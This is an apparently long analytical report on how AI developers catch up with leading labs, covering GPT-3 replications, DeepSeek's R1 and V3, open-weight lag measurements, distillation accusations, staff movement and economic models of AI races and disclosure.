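### Why small teams gained more

EleutherAI had few people and little computing power. Two members did most of the work on GPT-NeoX-20B, using 96 chips that the cloud company CoreWeave provided for free, and the group worked on its code for more than a year. Meta had a core team of 11 and used 992 chips. Working code from outside saves a large company less effort, because it already has engineers who have solved similar problems. Cottier is 90 percent confident that training code published a year or more after a model speeds up the leading developers' next models by no more than a month.

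Part of the difference comes from counting calendar time rather than hours worked. Most of EleutherAI's contributors worked far less than full-time, so they could take a month or more to do what Meta's engineers would have done in a week. Two months at EleutherAI may represent only a few weeks of full-time work.

Other publications made up for some of what OpenAI withheld. The chip maker Nvidia had released Megatron-LM, a program for training very large models on many chips at once, and EleutherAI, Meta and AI21 Labs all used it. Nvidia had a commercial reason to give it away, since it encourages people to train models on Nvidia's chips. EleutherAI published its text collection, the Pile, and Meta used parts of it for OPT-175B. A large company can benefit from openness among smaller ones, even if it gets little from a leader's code.

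EleutherAI had too few chips to train a model of GPT-3's size, even with OpenAI's code. The smaller model it did train, GPT-NeoX-20B, took about a third of GPT-3's compute and performed worse. The code would have helped EleutherAI finish that model sooner, but it would not have helped it reach GPT-3's level any sooner while chips were the constraint.

### What held followers back and what drove them on

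Cottier ranks access to compute as the greatest obstacle to building a GPT-3-like model, followed by expertise in machine learning and engineering. An average project spent about 16 times as much on compute as on salaries, with a range from 3 to 81.

Compute also became much cheaper while the followers waited. By Cottier's estimate, GPT-3's final training run cost OpenAI \$12 million (\$5–33 million) and OPT-175B's cost Meta \$1.7 million (\$1.5–2.3 million). Most of this sevenfold drop came from Nvidia's A100 chip, which could be up to six times as efficient as the V100s OpenAI had used. Even if the published settings saved Meta a fifth of the compute, the top of Cottier's range, the newer chips saved it far more.

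Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that helped followers, sponsored compute second and open-source training tools third. DeepMind and Google already had the chips, engineers and data, but in Cottier's view they had not yet realized how useful such models were, or how predictably they would improve with size.

Cottier thinks that if OpenAI had not published its papers on GPT-3 and on scaling laws, another developer would have needed about six months to find either result, with a range from 1 to 18 months. Cottier uses the same estimate for how much GPT-3 sped up DeepMind's and Google's work on larger language models. The estimate began with how early GPT-3 appeared. Based on the average trend in training compute, a model of that size would have arrived 25 months later, but only two months later based on the upper edge of the trend. A researcher at an AI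 safety laboratory thought GPT-3 had pushed others forward by about a year. The weighted average was 11 months, which Cottier cut to six, partly because a former Google engineer had not found GPT-3 surprising. Inputs of 2, 12 and 25 months can't produce a precise estimate, but all of them are longer than the six days or so that the settings may have saved Meta.

The publicity came mainly from people using the model. OpenAI released its paper on May 28, 2020 without the blog post that usually accompanied its major results. Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1 to 2 percent of their eventual peak until July 11. They peaked later that month, after early users posted examples on Twitter of GPT-3 writing working code. But search traffic is weak evidence of when DeepMind's or Google's researchers noticed GPT-3, and Cottier could not separate the effects of the paper, the later excitement and inside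 knowledge.

GPT-3's published size nevertheless helped show rivals that making a model larger could make it more capable. GPT-3 was similar in design to OpenAI's earlier GPT-2 but had more than a hundred times as many parameters. If OpenAI had shown GPT-3's abilities but kept its size secret, as it later did with GPT-4, rivals would have had a harder time telling whether size explained those abilities. This is the best historical argument that publishing scale figures can speed up even the strongest competitors. But they only had to learn once that size mattered, so a parameter count published today would not help them in the same way.

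### Holding the papers back

OpenAI and DeepMind both published later than they could have. Cottier guesses that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 seven months before the paper appeared and needed only three of those months to test the model and write the paper, which leaves a delay of four months. DeepMind published Gopher a year after training it, about nine months later than necessary. Both seem to have waited partly to delay wide access to a powerful model.

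Cottier believes the delays slowed followers significantly but does not estimate by how much. A follower that starts only after reading the paper loses roughly the length of the delay, while one that hears about the work earlier or is already pursuing the same idea loses less time.

### One author's judgments

These estimates of savings are all one person's judgments, based on a few models of the same kind. Cottier writes that many of the study's main conclusions are "not supported by much hard evidence". Cottier adds in the notes to the study's database that the data are incomplete and the sources are not always the most reliable available.

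The cases also lack a comparison group. All nine developers published their architecture and training settings, so Cottier could not observe how long followers take when a leader keeps these details secret. The study covers only publicly known models, so it would not include a company that matched GPT-3 without disclosing it.

Cottier's preferences do not explain the low estimates for leading developers. The study, published by Rethink Priorities, recommends more secrecy about datasets and important technical insights. Evidence that published details had greatly helped Google and DeepMind would have supported that recommendation, but Cottier found no significant effect on them beyond the insight that scaling worked. The ranking of compute above settings also seems more reliable than any single estimate, because the gap between the two is so large.

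### When the published advice was wrong

Later teams also copied a mistake about how to divide additional compute between a larger model and more training text. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers had published scaling laws recommending that, with ten times the compute, teams train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text.

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind tested this advice by training more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same rate, so ten times the compute calls for a model about 3.2 times as large, trained on about 3.2 times as much text. With a hundred times the compute, a developer following OpenAI's law from the same starting point would build a model three times as large as it should be under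 DeepMind's finding, and train it on a third of the text.

The mistake came partly from how OpenAI's researchers measured short training runs. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, which helps a model reach its lowest error by the end. OpenAI's team used the same schedule for every model and took some measurements partway through, when the rate was still high. Short runs therefore looked worse than they would have with a schedule that matched their length. This made small budgets seem to need more text than they did, so the need for text seemed to grow more slowly with budget than it actually did. Many of the models were also very small, with under 100 million parameters.

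DeepMind checked the new rule by training Chinchilla with as much compute as Gopher. On a broad test of academic knowledge, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent, compared with 60.0 for Gopher and 43.9 for GPT-3.

By then most large developers had made the same mistake:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
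| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | about 470 billion | 24 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

Hoffmann and colleagues trace the habit of training on about 300 billion tokens to both the scaling laws and GPT-3's example. To see how closely later developers followed those laws, we can use them to scale GPT-3 up to each later model's compute. For Gopher, this gives about 250 billion parameters and 340 billion tokens, not far from what DeepMind chose. For Megatron-Turing NLG, it gives about 360 billion parameters and 390 billion tokens. Microsoft and Nvidia made that model much larger than this and used less text than OpenAI had used for GPT-3, so the scaling laws alone can't explain their choice.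 Black and colleagues connect the general drive towards ever-larger models to the finding that performance improves predictably with size.

EleutherAI avoided the mistake, apparently by accident. It could not afford to train a model of GPT-3's size, and when its smaller model kept improving after one pass through the data, the team trained it for longer. The model's final ratio of training data to parameters was close to the one DeepMind would soon recommend.

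Cottier calculates that, under the corrected law, a model with 15 billion parameters and about 1.2 trillion tokens would match GPT-3 with a third of the compute. A team that copied GPT-3 at its original size therefore wasted about two-thirds of the compute in its final run. For OPT-175B, that comes to about \$1.1 million, more than twice what Meta saved by knowing the settings. Meta still may not have done better without OpenAI's papers, because it wanted a model comparable to GPT-3 that researchers could study, and it had no better rule to follow when it began.

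The mistake went uncorrected for a little over two years, until DeepMind published its results in March 2022. Those results were far more useful to later teams than GPT-3's settings had been. In May, Zhang and colleagues were already citing them to acknowledge that models like theirs might have been trained on too little text. A competitor could have learned the main finding from Gopher's and Chinchilla's scale figures and test scores alone.

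## Catching up since 2024: DeepSeek, open weights and other channels

The developers who copied GPT-3 could read how OpenAI had built it. The leading companies have since withheld their methods as well as their training figures, yet followers still catch up, often within months. OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in 2024 with almost no technical detail, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek matched it. DeepSeek then described its own models in enough detail for others to build on them.

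### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the model solved 74 percent of the problems on AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, while GPT-4o solved 12 percent. OpenAI explained the training only in outline, saying that reinforcement learning had taught the model to work through problems step by step and that its accuracy kept rising as OpenAI used more compute for this training or gave the model longer to think. Two graphs show these trends, but OpenAI did not disclose the amount of compute, the model's size, the data or the algorithm.

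OpenAI also hid o1's full reasoning from users and showed them a summary. It gave several reasons, including competitive advantage and a wish to monitor reasoning that it had not trained to look acceptable. A rival with the full text could have trained a model to imitate it. ARC Prize, which runs a well-known reasoning test, inferred that OpenAI was training o1 on large amounts of model-written reasoning, but could not tell how OpenAI chose the examples.

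### How soon DeepSeek matched it

DeepSeek released R1 on January 20, 2025, 130 days after OpenAI announced o1. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared it with the December 17 version of o1, which came out 34 days before R1. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the AIME problems and o1 solved 79.2 percent. R1 was slightly ahead on one coding test but behind on graduate-level science (71.5 percent against 75.7) and well behind on obscure facts (30.1 against 47.0). DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's own publications because access to the model was difficult in mainland China.

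DeepSeek had working reasoning models before January. It put a preview, R1-Lite, online in November 2024, ten weeks after o1. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), published in December, describes using a model from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning. Alibaba had also released an open-weight reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, by then.

Given these dates, OpenAI's silence can have delayed DeepSeek by at most 130 days. The delay was probably shorter, because even if OpenAI had published a complete recipe for o1 on the day of the announcement, DeepSeek would still have had to train and test a model.

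### What DeepSeek says it relied on

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, its own pre-trained model, and used a form of reinforcement learning called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which its researchers had published in early 2024, before o1 came out. For each problem, the model writes 16 answers. A program checks them against the known solution and gives each one a reward, then compares that reward with the rest of the group:

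advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and four of the 16 are correct. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the correct ones. PPO, an older method, usually needs a second model of similar size to estimate how well an answer is going. GRPO doesn't use one, which saves memory and compute.

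Guo and colleagues first applied this to V3-Base without showing it any worked examples of reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, the AIME score of the resulting model, R1-Zero, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. It wrote increasingly long answers and began to check its own work, but its answers mixed Chinese and English and were hard to read. To make R1, the team used a few thousand readable examples, another round of reinforcement learning, about 800,000 selected examples, and a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and safety.

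By this account, DeepSeek worked out the method from published research and its own experiments, including trials on a smaller model. But the first version of the R1 paper credited o1 with introducing the idea of improving answers through longer reasoning. OpenAI's graphs showed rivals that the approach kept improving with more compute, which is useful to know before paying for a large experiment. Rivals could have learned much of this from o1's scores and from watching it pause before answering, so the graphs' contribution is hard to estimate. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, attributes R1's early arrival to DeepSeek's quick turn to reasoning models, ahead of many American companies.

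### What DeepSeek published about V3

DeepSeek published the full scale of V3's training, including its hardware and cost. Training took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, or \$5.576 million at an assumed rental price of \$2 per chip-hour. This covers only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. R1 took another 147,000 chip-hours, or \$294,000, excluding trials on a smaller model.

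The same report explains the architecture. V3's layers contain many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. If the router sends too many tokens to some experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold them stand idle. Developers usually prevent this by adding a penalty for uneven use to the training error, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects only which experts the router picks. After every training step, the program lowers the bonus for overused experts and raises it for underused ones.

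V3 also needs less memory to generate text. A Transformer normally stores key and value vectors for each earlier token so that it can refer back to that token. V3 compresses these into one short vector for each token and reconstructs what it needs from that vector. DeepSeek calls this multi-head latent attention and had already tested it in V2.

### Who reused the architecture

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025, less than seven months after DeepSeek-V3, and described its architecture as similar to V3's.

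| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 61 | 61 |
| Width of each layer | 7,168 | 7,168 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 |
| Experts per layer, not counting shared ones | 256 | 384 |
| Total parameters | 671 billion | about 1 trillion |
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 32 billion |
| Tokens | 14.8 trillion | 15.5 trillion |
| Training compute | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

Moonshot kept V3's depth, width and attention method but ran its own experiments on the rest. It found that more experts improved the model for the same compute, and that halving the number of attention heads lowered accuracy only slightly while long texts took much less compute to process. It also used its own training algorithm. Moonshot avoided part of the search for an architecture by starting from DeepSeek's design, though nobody has published an estimate of how many weeks that saved.

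V3 continued to influence other models after Kimi K2. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) surveys ten open-weight releases from January and February 2026. One of them, Z.ai's GLM-5, combines DeepSeek's latent attention with a later DeepSeek technique for handling long texts. Developers could take most of these design details from the weights and the code that runs them, so withholding V3's chip-hours or token count would not have stopped them from copying the design.

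### How others replicated R1

DeepSeek released R1's weights and described its method, but kept the training data and training code. Others found gaps in the description. In March 2025, a team led by ByteDance applied a plain version of GRPO, DeepSeek's reinforcement learning algorithm, to Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and scored 30 percent on the AIME math test. DeepSeek had reported 47 percent for reinforcement learning on the same base model. The ByteDance team then made four changes to the method and reached 50 percent in half as many training steps as DeepSeek. It published the changes with its code and data, so other teams did not have to repeat the work.

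Smaller projects saved far more by starting from DeepSeek's weights. DeepSeek had used R1's 800,000 examples to train six smaller models based on Qwen and Llama, and released those models too. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the costs of several projects that followed. DeepScaleR spent about \$4,500 on further reinforcement learning for the smallest of the six models, and Open-RS3 used only 96 hours on an older Nvidia chip. Neither could have done this from a written recipe alone, because both relied on abilities their starting models had already learned from R1.

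A published recipe did not always reduce the compute a developer used. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, used about 258,000 H800-hours to train its M1 model with reinforcement learning in June 2025, more than DeepSeek had used for all of R1's additional training. MiniMax had developed its own algorithm and completed this stage in three weeks.

### What others did with the scale figures

The clearest uses of V3's scale figures come from people who were not trying to build a rival model. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used them to test a formula for training costs. The formula predicted 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. Allowing 20 tokens for each of V3's 671 billion parameters also gave a total close to its token count, but that match may be a coincidence, since V3 was trained on 400 tokens for each active parameter.

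*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists V3's figures beside those of other models to show what a government might need to train its own. The numbers could help a government, as a potential follower, decide whether to start. They could also mislead it, because \$5.6 million would not pay for the research that preceded the final run.

The same list shows that the figures help little without the method. The Swiss public model Apertus-70B has about a tenth of V3's parameters but uses all of them for every token. Training it on about 15 trillion tokens took roughly 6 million H200 chip-hours, more than twice V3's total. By the usual rule, Apertus needed 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about double V3's compute, so most of the difference in chip-hours comes from V3's sparse design. A developer that wants to train with as few chip-hours as V3 has to copy that design and get it to work.

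### Whether the gap widened

If withholding information slowed followers, the gap between leaders and followers should have grown after OpenAI stopped publishing its training-scale figures in March 2023. Most measurements of this gap compare open-weight models with closed ones.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm, finds that open models caught up with GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, after OpenAI had released it in early 2023. DeepSeek's V3 matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out.

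*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time between the release of the first closed model to reach a given score on an index of general ability and the day an open-weight model with the same score became public. By this measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. The gap is smallest on release day and then grows until a better open-weight model comes out. None had by December 3, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

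Epoch AI avoids this by averaging over every day in a period. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model and finds the last date on which no closed model was clearly better, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. From January to May 2026, the lag averaged four months, or six if the open model has to score higher outright. An earlier Epoch AI estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

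The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can attack computer systems. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag of two recent open models at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* measured the lag of Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 using a separate index from Epoch AI.

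| Measure | Model or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, on release day | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 71 days |
| General ability, on release day | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 130 days |
| General ability, on release day | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 95 days |
| General ability, on release day | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days |
| General ability, average over a period | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
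| General ability, average over a period | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cybersecurity, AISI's tests | most of 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Cybersecurity, AISI's tests | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cybersecurity, Epoch AI's index | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months |

These measurements don't clearly show the lag growing. The general averages rose by a month, while the lag on AISI's tests shrank. Mozilla compared the length of the tasks that models can complete and found a lag of about 4.4 months, close to Epoch AI's.

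Followers appear to be catching up if the series starts at V3's release in December 2024, but may appear to be falling behind if it starts at R1, released just one month later. *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts the widest gap at 9.8 months, at V3's release, and finds that it had narrowed to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. *How far behind are open models?* instead finds the smallest gap around R1.

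The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 tests and estimates that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers of open models tune them more closely to public tests, so averages on those tests probably understate the lag.

### Why the trend cannot settle the question

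If secrecy added two months to followers' delay while distillation and better hardware removed three, the gap would shrink by a month even though secrecy worked. None of the three leading companies kept publishing, so there is no open leader to compare them with. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's scale and its recipe at the same time, so even a sudden widening of the gap in 2023 would not have shown which of the two mattered.

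Release dates also don't accurately measure the gap in ability. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, but gave access only to selected defenders. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. Anthropic must have had its model for some time before the announcement, so Z.ai was further behind than the public dates suggest.

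Open-weight models are also an imperfect stand-in for followers. Meta's Muse Spark, released in April 2026, is closed, and so are some of Alibaba's strongest models. If a follower catches up by releasing a closed model, open models look further behind.

The first deliberate replication of GPT-3 took 23 months even with a published method, far longer than recent followers have needed without one. But interest and investment in AI have grown so much since then that this comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of secrecy.

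### Distillation

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, can transfer a leader's abilities without any technical disclosure. In DeepSeek's experiments, reinforcement learning brought Qwen2.5-32B to 47 percent on AIME, but training the same model on R1's answers brought it to 72.6 percent.

OpenAI told the Financial Times in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models, and it repeated the accusation to the US Congress in February 2026. Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek say that V3-Base learned from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3 may therefore have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly, but DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add such text in the final phase of pre-training.

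DeepSeek says V3-Base's training data ended in July 2024, two months before OpenAI announced o1, so it can't have included o1's answers. It says R1-Zero then learned to reason without worked examples, and that R1's first examples were built from R1-Zero's answers. If this account is accurate, DeepSeek did not produce R1 by distilling o1, although older OpenAI models may have contributed to its base model. Outsiders can't check the account because DeepSeek has not released the data.

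Anthropic made a more specific accusation in February 2026. It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. It also said that DeepSeek had sometimes asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer step by step. The evidence comes from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic competes with all three companies.

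If the numbers are right, DeepSeek collected less than a fifth as many exchanges as the 800,000 examples it used to train its six small models. That could help with particular skills but would hardly explain a whole model. Moonshot and MiniMax collected several times 800,000, enough to make a real difference to post-training. Neither could have replaced pre-training this way, since even 13 million exchanges, at the average length of R1's examples, come to only about 70 billion tokens, less than half a percent of V3's training text.

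Distillation might also help explain why followers have stayed a few months behind. They need access to a model before they can copy its answers, and collecting and training on those answers takes time. Leaders can slow distillation by blocking accounts and hiding their models' reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1, but not by withholding FLOP counts.

### Staff and leaks

Researchers who change jobs take knowledge with them, including knowledge of failed experiments that papers leave out. In mid-2025, Meta hired several researchers from OpenAI, among them Trapit Bansal, who had worked on o1, and Shengjia Zhao, who became chief scientist of Meta's new AI laboratory. Less than a year later, Meta released Muse Spark, which scored 155 on Epoch AI's index, one point below the GPT-5.4 model that OpenAI had released a month earlier. Meta was also spending heavily on chips, so the new hires don't account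 for all of its progress.

Staff also move between followers. The R1 paper's author list marks several people as having left DeepSeek. One of them, Fuli Luo, went on to lead the MiMo team at the phone maker Xiaomi. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) ranks Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro and Kimi K2.6 as the joint best open-weight models in April 2026, two points ahead of DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

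Leaks gave rivals some warning of o1. In July 2024, two months before the announcement, Reuters reported that OpenAI was working on a reasoning project called Strawberry. One source compared it to a method Stanford researchers published in 2022, in which a model learns from its own successful reasoning. The comparison pointed competitors in roughly the right direction, but there is no evidence that DeepSeek acted on it. DeepSeek had published GRPO several months earlier and was already using it to teach models mathematics.

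### Other followers' papers and access to chips

Followers' publications have partly replaced what the leaders stopped publishing. Moonshot could start from V3's architecture, and developers of reasoning models could use both R1's method and ByteDance's corrections to it. A leader that withholds its methods can therefore delay followers only until one of them finds a good alternative and publishes it. For o1, that took about four months.

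Followers have also improved a great deal without much more compute, as estimates from Epoch AI show:

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Score on Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 142 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148 |
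| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150 |

DeepSeek gained 13 points in a year with only about 27 percent more training compute. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months after it, using roughly a tenth of the compute, though the GPT-5 compute figure is little more than a guess. Compute has been the largest factor in performance at the frontier, but a follower can come close while spending less because it can use better methods and may also learn from the leader's outputs.

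Chips still limit what followers can do. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips that Nvidia made for China to comply with American export rules. DeepSeek's engineers avoided most of the resulting delay by having the chips exchange data while they calculated, and they also published that method. Changes in chip supply could widen or narrow the gap between leaders and followers regardless of what the leaders disclose.

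Lambert expects closed developers to gain a different kind of advantage. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026*, he suggests they may keep training their models on feedback from their many users, something that developers of downloadable models would find hard to copy.

However, access to chips does not explain which followers are closest to the frontier. Amazon, which faces no export restrictions on the chips it buys, released the leading American open-weight model, Ergo, on December 1, 2026. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was 177 days behind the frontier on December 3, nearly three months further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

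## When news of a rival's progress makes a competitor speed up

News of a rival's progress can change a company's plans even if it contains nothing the company could copy, as publicity about GPT-3 seems to have done. A company that learns it is behind may buy more chips, move staff or shorten its safety tests, or it may give up. Economists and political scientists have built mathematical models to predict which reaction is likely, and a few recent episodes show how companies have reacted in practice.

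### When teams know each other's strength

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a race to build the first powerful AI. A journal published the paper in 2016, and several later models build on it. Each team has a capability c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score wins:

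score = c − s

Precautions slow a team down, so it can go faster by dropping some. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 1, a team thinks another team's success is as bad as a disaster.

Teams in this model never learn each other's methods, and their capabilities never change. Information can only affect how many precautions they take. With two teams, the best choices are:

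| What each team knows | Safety level it chooses (at most 1) |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | μ ÷ 2e |
| Only its own capability, x | x ÷ (1 + e) |
| Both capabilities | Δ ÷ e for the leader, where Δ is the size of its lead |

Suppose that e is 1, μ is 2, and the teams' capabilities are 1.8 and 1.5. If the leader knows only its own capability, it expects to win and chooses a safety level of 0.9, which leaves a 10 percent chance of disaster. If both teams know both capabilities, the follower sees that it might win by dropping precautions. The leader then lowers its own safety level to 0.3, the point at which the follower no longer finds the attempt worth the risk, and the chance of disaster rises to 70 percent. But if the follower's capability were only 0.5, the leader would know that it could not be overtaken and would take every precaution.

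The effect of information therefore depends on how often races are close. The formulas give these average chances of disaster for two teams:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know both capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Teams that know only their own capability take large risks when they are weak. A weak team wins only if the other is weak too, which is rare when capabilities vary widely. When teams know both capabilities, they take risks whenever the race is close, even if both are strong. Public knowledge is therefore more dangerous in the first two rows. In the last row, capabilities vary less and both teams are often weak, so public knowledge makes the race safer.

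AI developers are already between the second condition and the third, because they can use each other's products and roughly estimate each other's models and computing capacity. Publishing a compute figure would move them only part of the way to the third, so the rise from 33 to 42 percent overstates the effect one figure could have, even if the model were otherwise accurate.

### When luck matters

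In that model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They write k for a state's capability minus its safety level, and give the first of two states this chance of winning:

chance of winning = exp(m × k₁) ÷ (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6, and 99 percent if m is 50.

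When m is low, dropping precautions adds little to a state's chance of winning, so even states that know they are close stay careful. In the main example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, races are riskier when each state knows both capabilities than when it knows only its own if m is above 6, and safer if m is below 6. Greater enmity makes races more dangerous under all three conditions.

It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is (m). Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be high when a new technology is a further version of an existing one, and developers can predict fairly well what more compute will do for a given method. But models trained with the same compute differ greatly in performance, and a company that comes second can still sell its product. Both facts suggest a lower m, and so less danger from publishing figures.

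The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 has been cited as an example of a public demonstration that started a race between close rivals. President Eisenhower had not treated the American satellite program as urgent, but he gave it priority after the launch. The United States put up its own satellite in January 1958, only four months later, so most of the work must have been done already. Sputnik also resembles a product release more than a compute figure, since it showed that the Soviet method worked.

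South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990 and did not set off a race with its rivals. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, and the cases differ in many ways besides secrecy, so they are weak evidence that secrecy prevented a race.

### How secrecy can also cause a race

A company or country that lacks good information may overestimate its rival. In 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. When the United States learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles, it already had 40.

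An accurate Soviet missile count would have calmed American fears sooner, but it might not have stopped the buildup. The United States built over 900 more missiles in the four years after it learned how few the Soviets had.

AI companies could make a similar mistake if they overestimate the compute used to train a rival's efficient model and buy more chips than they need to keep up. An official compute figure would correct the overestimate.

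Secrecy also makes it harder for companies to agree to slow down. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development to give safety research time to catch up, and the heads of several other American AI companies supported the idea. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each choose how fast to develop AI, from zero to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed speed slower than full speed. Whenever the stronger company's AI is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits.

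If the risk is low, the companies race. If it is high enough, each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. In between, either can happen, depending on what each company expects the other to do. Holding back is harder to sustain when a company can hide its progress for a while, because a company that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival responds. Suppose the safe pace is half of full speed and progress stays hidden for six months. A company that secretly went at full speed could then build a lead equal to three months' work at that speed before anyone noticed.

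This is a good argument for disclosure, but it requires information about unreleased models. Developers that publish compute figures generally do so when they release a model, and by then rivals can test the model itself. A figure reported during training would be a more useful warning that someone had broken an agreement.

### When a lead discourages rivals

A company may want its rivals to know how far ahead it is. *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race* (Kocourek, 2021) models two firms that each need two breakthroughs to win a patent. Each firm chooses how hard to work, and each additional unit of effort costs more than the last.

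News of a firm's progress can discourage a distant rival but spur on a close one. When both firms know each other's position, a firm with no breakthrough works less hard if its rival has one, because it is less likely to win. A firm that already has a breakthrough works harder if its rival has one too. By Kocourek's equations, the drop in effort is about 30 percent and the rise about 76 percent if firms value later profits as much as immediate ones.

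In Kocourek's model, firms can prove they have made a breakthrough without revealing how, much as Samsung did by publishing a video of its folding phone. A firm reveals its breakthrough immediately only if research is difficult, because its rival then probably has no breakthrough and will not have one soon. When research is easy, both firms stay silent. Once one firm has revealed its success, the other never reveals its own.

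Kocourek has since developed this work with Eugen Kováč in a 2026 paper. According to *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026), they work out when news of progress discourages a rival from continuing. Shao, Wu and Zhang (2026) study milestones that show both that a project is feasible, which encourages rivals, and that the leader is further ahead, which discourages them. Firms disclose these milestones when they expect the discouragement to be stronger.

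Zhang (2024), in *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures*, examined how drug companies changed their investment after competitors announced early clinical trials. Companies invested less in a disease area when a strong competitor announced a trial there, but more when a weak one did. They may take a weak competitor's trial as a sign that the area is promising and still think they can compete there.

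News from a leading AI company may discourage weaker developers less than that pattern implies, because the best open-weight models have recently been only a few months behind the leaders, and the leading closed developers are often even closer to each other. Kocourek's model suggests that such close rivals would speed up. A follower that cannot win also has less reason to stop in AI, because no single patent ends the race.

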